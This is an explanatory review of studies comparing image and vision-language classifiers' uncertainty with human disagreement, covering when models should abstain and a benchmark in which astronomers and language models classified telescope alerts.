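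| People | Networks | CIFAR-10H | FER+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| unanimous | unanimous | 33.1% | 22.8% |
| divided | unanimous | 50.4% | 33.5% |
| unanimous | divided | 2.6% | 5.2% |
| divided | divided | 13.9% | 38.5% |

On half of the CIFAR-10H images and a third of the FER+ faces, people gave more than one answer while all eight networks returned the same class.

A single network's uncertainty also correlated only modestly with the entropy of human answers, with rank correlations of 0.24 to 0.35 on CIFAR-10H and 0.41 to 0.55 on FER+. Averaging the entropies of all eight networks raised the correlations only to 0.36 and 0.57. Singh and Pakrashi conclude that these networks' uncertainty mostly does not track human ambiguity.

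Their counts do show a weak relationship between disagreement among people and disagreement among networks. On CIFAR-10H, the networks gave conflicting classes for 22% of the images that divided people and 7% of the images that did not. On FER+, the figures were 54% and 19%. The chance-corrected agreement (kappa) between human unanimity and network unanimity is 0.11 on CIFAR-10H and 0.27 on FER+. The classes that caused the most disagreement were also roughly the same for people and networks: deer and cats in CIFAR-10H, and contempt, disgust and fear in FER+.

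Singh and Pakrashi suggest that the match is better on FER+ because its training labels were decided by a majority vote among several people. That is possible, but the two datasets differ in other ways. People disagree far more about the faces in FER+ than about the images in CIFAR-10H (the average normalised entropy is 0.247, against 0.075), so there is more variation for a network's uncertainty to reflect.

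### How much of the division is real

The 50.4% figure depends on counting an image as divided if even one of about 51 people gave a different answer. If 1% of clicks were accidental, about 40% of clear images would get at least one different answer, so many of the 5,044 images in this group could be ones that nobody found difficult. Accidental clicks less easily explain the FER+ figure of 33.5%, because each face has only about ten answers.

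A second experiment in the study has the same problem. Singh and Pakrashi set a threshold of 0.95 on the average top output of the eight networks, which accepted 84.0% of the CIFAR-10H images and 49.1% of the faces. Human disagreement among the accepted images was still 0.057 and 0.156, respectively, and they take this as a sign that a threshold removes little ambiguity.

Both values correspond to few dissenting votes. With eight possible emotions, one dissenter among ten people gives a normalised entropy of 0.156, which equals the average for the accepted faces. On CIFAR-10H, one dissenter among 51 people gives 0.04, and two dissenters who chose the same label give 0.07.

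The threshold also tended to reject images that people found hard to classify. Based on the overall averages, the rejected images had a mean human entropy of about 0.17 on CIFAR-10H, three times that of the accepted images, and about 0.33 on FER+, twice that of the accepted images.

Averages can still hide a few strongly divided images among many easy ones. Singh and Pakrashi's plots show that the images on which all networks agreed span the full range of human disagreement, including some that split people badly. Their counts group these with images that drew only one stray vote, so measuring how common they are would require a stricter definition of division.

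### What the mismatch means for each reason to abstain

Most of the networks disagreed with the most common human answer on only 8 of the 5,044 CIFAR-10H images that divided people but not networks. On FER+, they did so on 103 of 1,195 such images.

These results are mostly reassuring for someone who wants a classifier to abstain when it is likely to err. Refusing all 5,044 images would give up 5,036 correct answers to avoid eight errors. Under Chow's rule, that is worthwhile only if one error is at least as bad as about 630 refusals. For the 1,195 faces, the threshold is about 12 refusals, which some users might well accept. On the FER+ faces that divided people, agreement among the networks still helped predict errors. Most of the networks were wrong on 9% of these faces when the networks were unanimous and on 36% when they were divided too.

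Deferring to a person would probably not help on most of these CIFAR-10H images. The simulated expert in Mozannar and Sontag's experiment, drawn from the same human answers, was right about 95% of the time overall. The networks matched the majority human answer on 99.8% of the 5,044 images, so a single reviewer would probably introduce more mistakes than they removed. A voting panel could do better but would cost more.

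The human standard changes the judgement for only part of the group. Under VisAlign's cut-off, a classifier should classify an image that 50 people call a cat and one calls a dog, because more than half named the animal. A human-like classifier should hesitate on an image that splits people evenly, even if its answer matches the recorded label.

Singh and Pakrashi argue that when networks and people agree on the label, a mismatch in their uncertainty is harmless only if the truth is known. In use, an uncertainty score determines which cases get a second look before anyone knows the right answers, so a score that follows human judgement poorly could do harm.

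The reply has some merit for new kinds of image, since a rate of 8 errors in 5,044 on one test set may not hold for them. But it doesn't show that human disagreement would give a better warning on those images. A labelled sample of them would measure the networks' errors directly, while a survey would measure how much people disagree. The argument is stronger for faces, where there may be no correct label beyond what people see. If seven people call a face surprised and three call it afraid, a confident "surprise" matches the majority but leaves out the fear that three people saw.

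Their practical recommendation doesn't depend on this dispute. Anyone who wants to use a classifier's uncertainty to estimate human doubt should first check how well the two match on test images that several people have each labeled.

### Training networks on human answers

Singh and Pakrashi regard the confident agreement of their networks as the expected result of training on one label per image. An earlier study by Mendes, Romano and Garlan, *Uncertainty Estimation by Human Perception versus Neural Models*, measured how much human labels change the picture. They tried six ways of estimating or correcting uncertainty, including deep ensembles and recalibration, on three collections. CIFAR-N adds further human labels to CIFAR-10, and ImageNet-16H has 4,800 photographs from 16 classes with added noise. The table gives the correlation between the entropy of the networks' outputs and the entropy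 of human answers:

| Collection | Ordinary training | Best of six methods | Trained on human label distributions |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10H | 0.22 | 0.24 | 0.34 |
| CIFAR-N | 0.003 | 0.005 | 0.09 |
| ImageNet-16H | 0.34 | 0.35 | 0.47 |

Training on human distributions brought the classifiers' uncertainty closer to people's on all three collections, while choosing a better uncertainty method made almost no difference. Even so, a correlation of 0.47 accounts for only about 22% of the variation in human entropy.

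Mendes and colleagues found weak but statistically significant correlations on CIFAR-10H and ImageNet-16H and no significant correlation on CIFAR-N, so their summary that there is no significant correlation is too strong. Each image in CIFAR-N and ImageNet-16H has only about four to six human answers, which makes the human entropy a rough estimate and lowers any correlation.

They also grouped the images by whether people and the network classified them correctly. They reported no clear pattern, but their table shows one. On images that people got right and the network got wrong, the correlation never exceeded 0.05 on CIFAR-10H or 0.10 on ImageNet-16H with any method. On the other images, it was around 0.2 or higher for most methods. People seldom disagree much about images they classify correctly, so their doubt could hardly have helped predict these errors.

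How closely a classifier's outputs match human uncertainty depends on its training goal as well as its labels. Chang Ortega, Le Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative*, trained 11 versions of one network, varying the balance between two goals. One was to name the right class, and the other was to model what the training images look like, by scoring them higher than artificial images produced during training. On CIFAR-10H, the outputs came closest to the human distributions when training combined both goals, and were less close at either extreme. The same held for five other comparisons with people, such as judgements of glossiness and the choice between an object's shape and its texture.

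In one of those comparisons, Chang Ortega and colleagues measured whether networks misclassify the same distorted photographs as people do. On this measure, two people agree with each other only to a kappa of about 0.39, which limits what any classifier can achieve. Individuals therefore fail on partly different images, and a classifier can match the doubts of the population without matching those of any one person.

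### Questions about pictures

Vision-language models can be tested in the same way if several people answer each question about a picture. *Mind the Uncertainty in Human Disagreement* (Lan, Frassinelli and Plank, 2024) used VQA 2.0, a dataset in which ten people answered each question and said whether they were confident. The paper tested BEiT3, the strongest model on that dataset at the time, and the older LXMERT, leaving out questions that everyone answered the same way.

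They then corrected each model's confidence with temperature scaling, in two ways. One correction made confidence match accuracy, and the other made the outputs match the human distribution. For BEiT3, the results were:

| BEiT3 | Temperature | KL divergence from people | Total variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| uncorrected | 1 | 1.70 | 0.44 |
| corrected towards accuracy | 0.6 | 3.23 | 0.49 |
| corrected towards people | 2.0 | 0.65 | 0.34 |

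BEiT3 needed more confidence to match its accuracy but less to match people. The accuracy measure helps explain this because it gives an answer full marks if at least three of the ten people gave it. A model that reproduces the share of people who gave each answer can therefore look underconfident, as it does with the majority labels that Baan and colleagues criticised. LXMERT, which was less accurate, needed almost no change to match its accuracy, and its distance from people fell slightly.

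However, the human distribution in this study is unusual because Lan and colleagues weight each answer by the average confidence of the people who gave it, not by how many gave it. If eight people say "green", one says "yellow" and one says "blue", all with the same confidence, the three answers get equal weight. This makes the target flatter than the actual votes, which probably explains part of the benefit of a high temperature. It may also explain why both models were furthest from people on the questions that people answered most confidently, a result that surprised Lan and colleagues. On those questions, a model that sensibly favours the popular answer is far from a target that gives all the answers similar weight.

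People also disagree about pictures for reasons that have little to do with what they can see. *Visual Question* (2016) lists ambiguous or insufficient visual evidence as a cause of disagreement, along with ambiguous or subjective questions, mistakes, lack of expertise, synonyms and different levels of detail. If half the respondents write "sofa" and half write "couch", the answers are evenly split but nobody is in doubt, so abstaining would be pointless.

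A 2026 method tries to separate the question's contribution from the picture's. Chun, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CoMet*, define the uncertainty of an answer as

uncertainty = log K + 2 log Z₁ − log Z₂

Here K is the number of answers the question allows, Z₁ is the average probability that a candidate answer fits the picture, and Z₂ is the average of the squares of those probabilities. Suppose a question about a letter on a bottle allows 26 answers, and three of them, O, Q and D, fit a blurred photograph perfectly while the rest do not fit at all. Z₁ and Z₂ are then both 3/26, and the formula reduces to log 3, or about 1.1. In this case the uncertainty is the logarithm of the number of plausible answers, which is close to what a spread of human answers would measure.

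Chun and colleagues mainly tested how well the method flags likely errors. On models including Qwen3-VL, it did this better than earlier methods. Their test sets include VQA 2.0 and VizWiz, a set of photographs and questions from blind people. Both have ten human answers per question, so they would also allow a direct comparison with human doubt.

### Refusals aimed at ambiguous cases

The vesicle program of Jhawar and colleagues learns two models, one of how two vesicles move when they are joined and one of how they move when they are separate. Each model predicts each next frame of a new video, and the program chooses the answer whose model makes smaller errors. If both models predict about equally well, the program abstains.

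In this simple form, the method uses no information about which cases are ambiguous. On ten independently simulated datasets at 80% coverage, its selective risk was 3.80%, nearly the same as a deep ensemble's 3.82%. But 39.1% of its abstentions were on ambiguous cases, compared with 35.1% of the ensemble's.

Much larger gains came from training the abstention mechanism with labels that marked which cases were ambiguous. When Jhawar and colleagues shuffled those labels or trained the mechanism on errors alone, the share of abstentions on ambiguous cases dropped by 11 to 13 percentage points, while selective risk improved by about half a point. Targeting ambiguous cases therefore slightly increased errors, because the program would have classified some of those cases correctly.

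They also ran the trained program, unchanged, on 11 videos of real vesicles, having used three-dimensional imaging to establish which were connected. It answered on eight and was right each time. The three refusals included the only separated pair, which it would have called connected if forced to answer. This is encouraging, but a single separated pair shows little about how often the program would decline to answer in such cases.

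None of this compares the program with people, since the simulator sets how ambiguous each case is.

### Astronomers who could decline

In *AstroAlertBench* (Chen, Xiao and colleagues, 2026), five astronomers each judged the same 15 alerts from a telescope survey that flags changes in the night sky. Each alert consists of three tiny images and some measurements. The task is to classify it as a supernova, an active galactic nucleus (the bright centre of some galaxies), a variable star, an asteroid or an artefact, but the astronomers could also answer "Don't Know".

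They abstained on 8 of 75 occasions. Of the 67 answers they gave, 23 matched the reference label, an accuracy of 34.3%, compared with 30.7% if the refusals count as errors. Chen and colleagues interpret the difference of almost four points as a sign that abstention carried some information about difficulty.

The comparison cannot show that. Removing eight responses scored as wrong raises accuracy no matter which alerts the astronomers skipped. A fair baseline would use the answers they would have given if forced to choose. If they had guessed at random among five classes, they would have got one or two of the eight right, for an overall accuracy of about 33%. The gain from refusing would then shrink to one to two points, and with so few answers, the margin of error is several times larger than that gain.

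The astronomers also disagreed widely with one another. Individual accuracy ranged from 13% to 47%, and a majority chose the reference label on only 4 of the 15 alerts. Even experts who are allowed to abstain can therefore be a poor standard for a classifier when the task is hard and each alert contains little evidence. The reference labels came from an existing classification project, so some of the apparent errors could be defensible readings of the images.

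The 13 model configurations, drawn from the GPT, Claude, Gemini, Qwen and Kimi families of early 2026, had no option to refuse. The best, Claude Opus 4.7 with extended reasoning, was right on 53% of the same 15 alerts and 61% of the full set of 1,500. Each model also rated the quality of its own reasoning from 0 to 5, which could serve as a confidence score, but most ratings varied too little for that. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave itself an average rating of 4.89 and got 42% of the alerts right. The more accurate configurations tended to give themselves lower ratings.

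Claude Opus 4.7 without extended reasoning gave the ratings that best separated right answers from wrong ones. Extended reasoning raised its accuracy from 49% to 61%, but it then gave easy and difficult alerts almost equally high ratings. An engineer who chose the more accurate configuration would therefore lose most of the information needed to decide when the model should abstain.

A similar contrast appeared in a task without pictures. In *Artificial Phantasia* (2025), people and language models followed written instructions to build a mental image and then named the object it formed. People gave some form of "I don't know" 54 times, and the models never did. Some of the models could give noncommittal replies, since they answered with phrases such as "blank slate" when they received no instructions.
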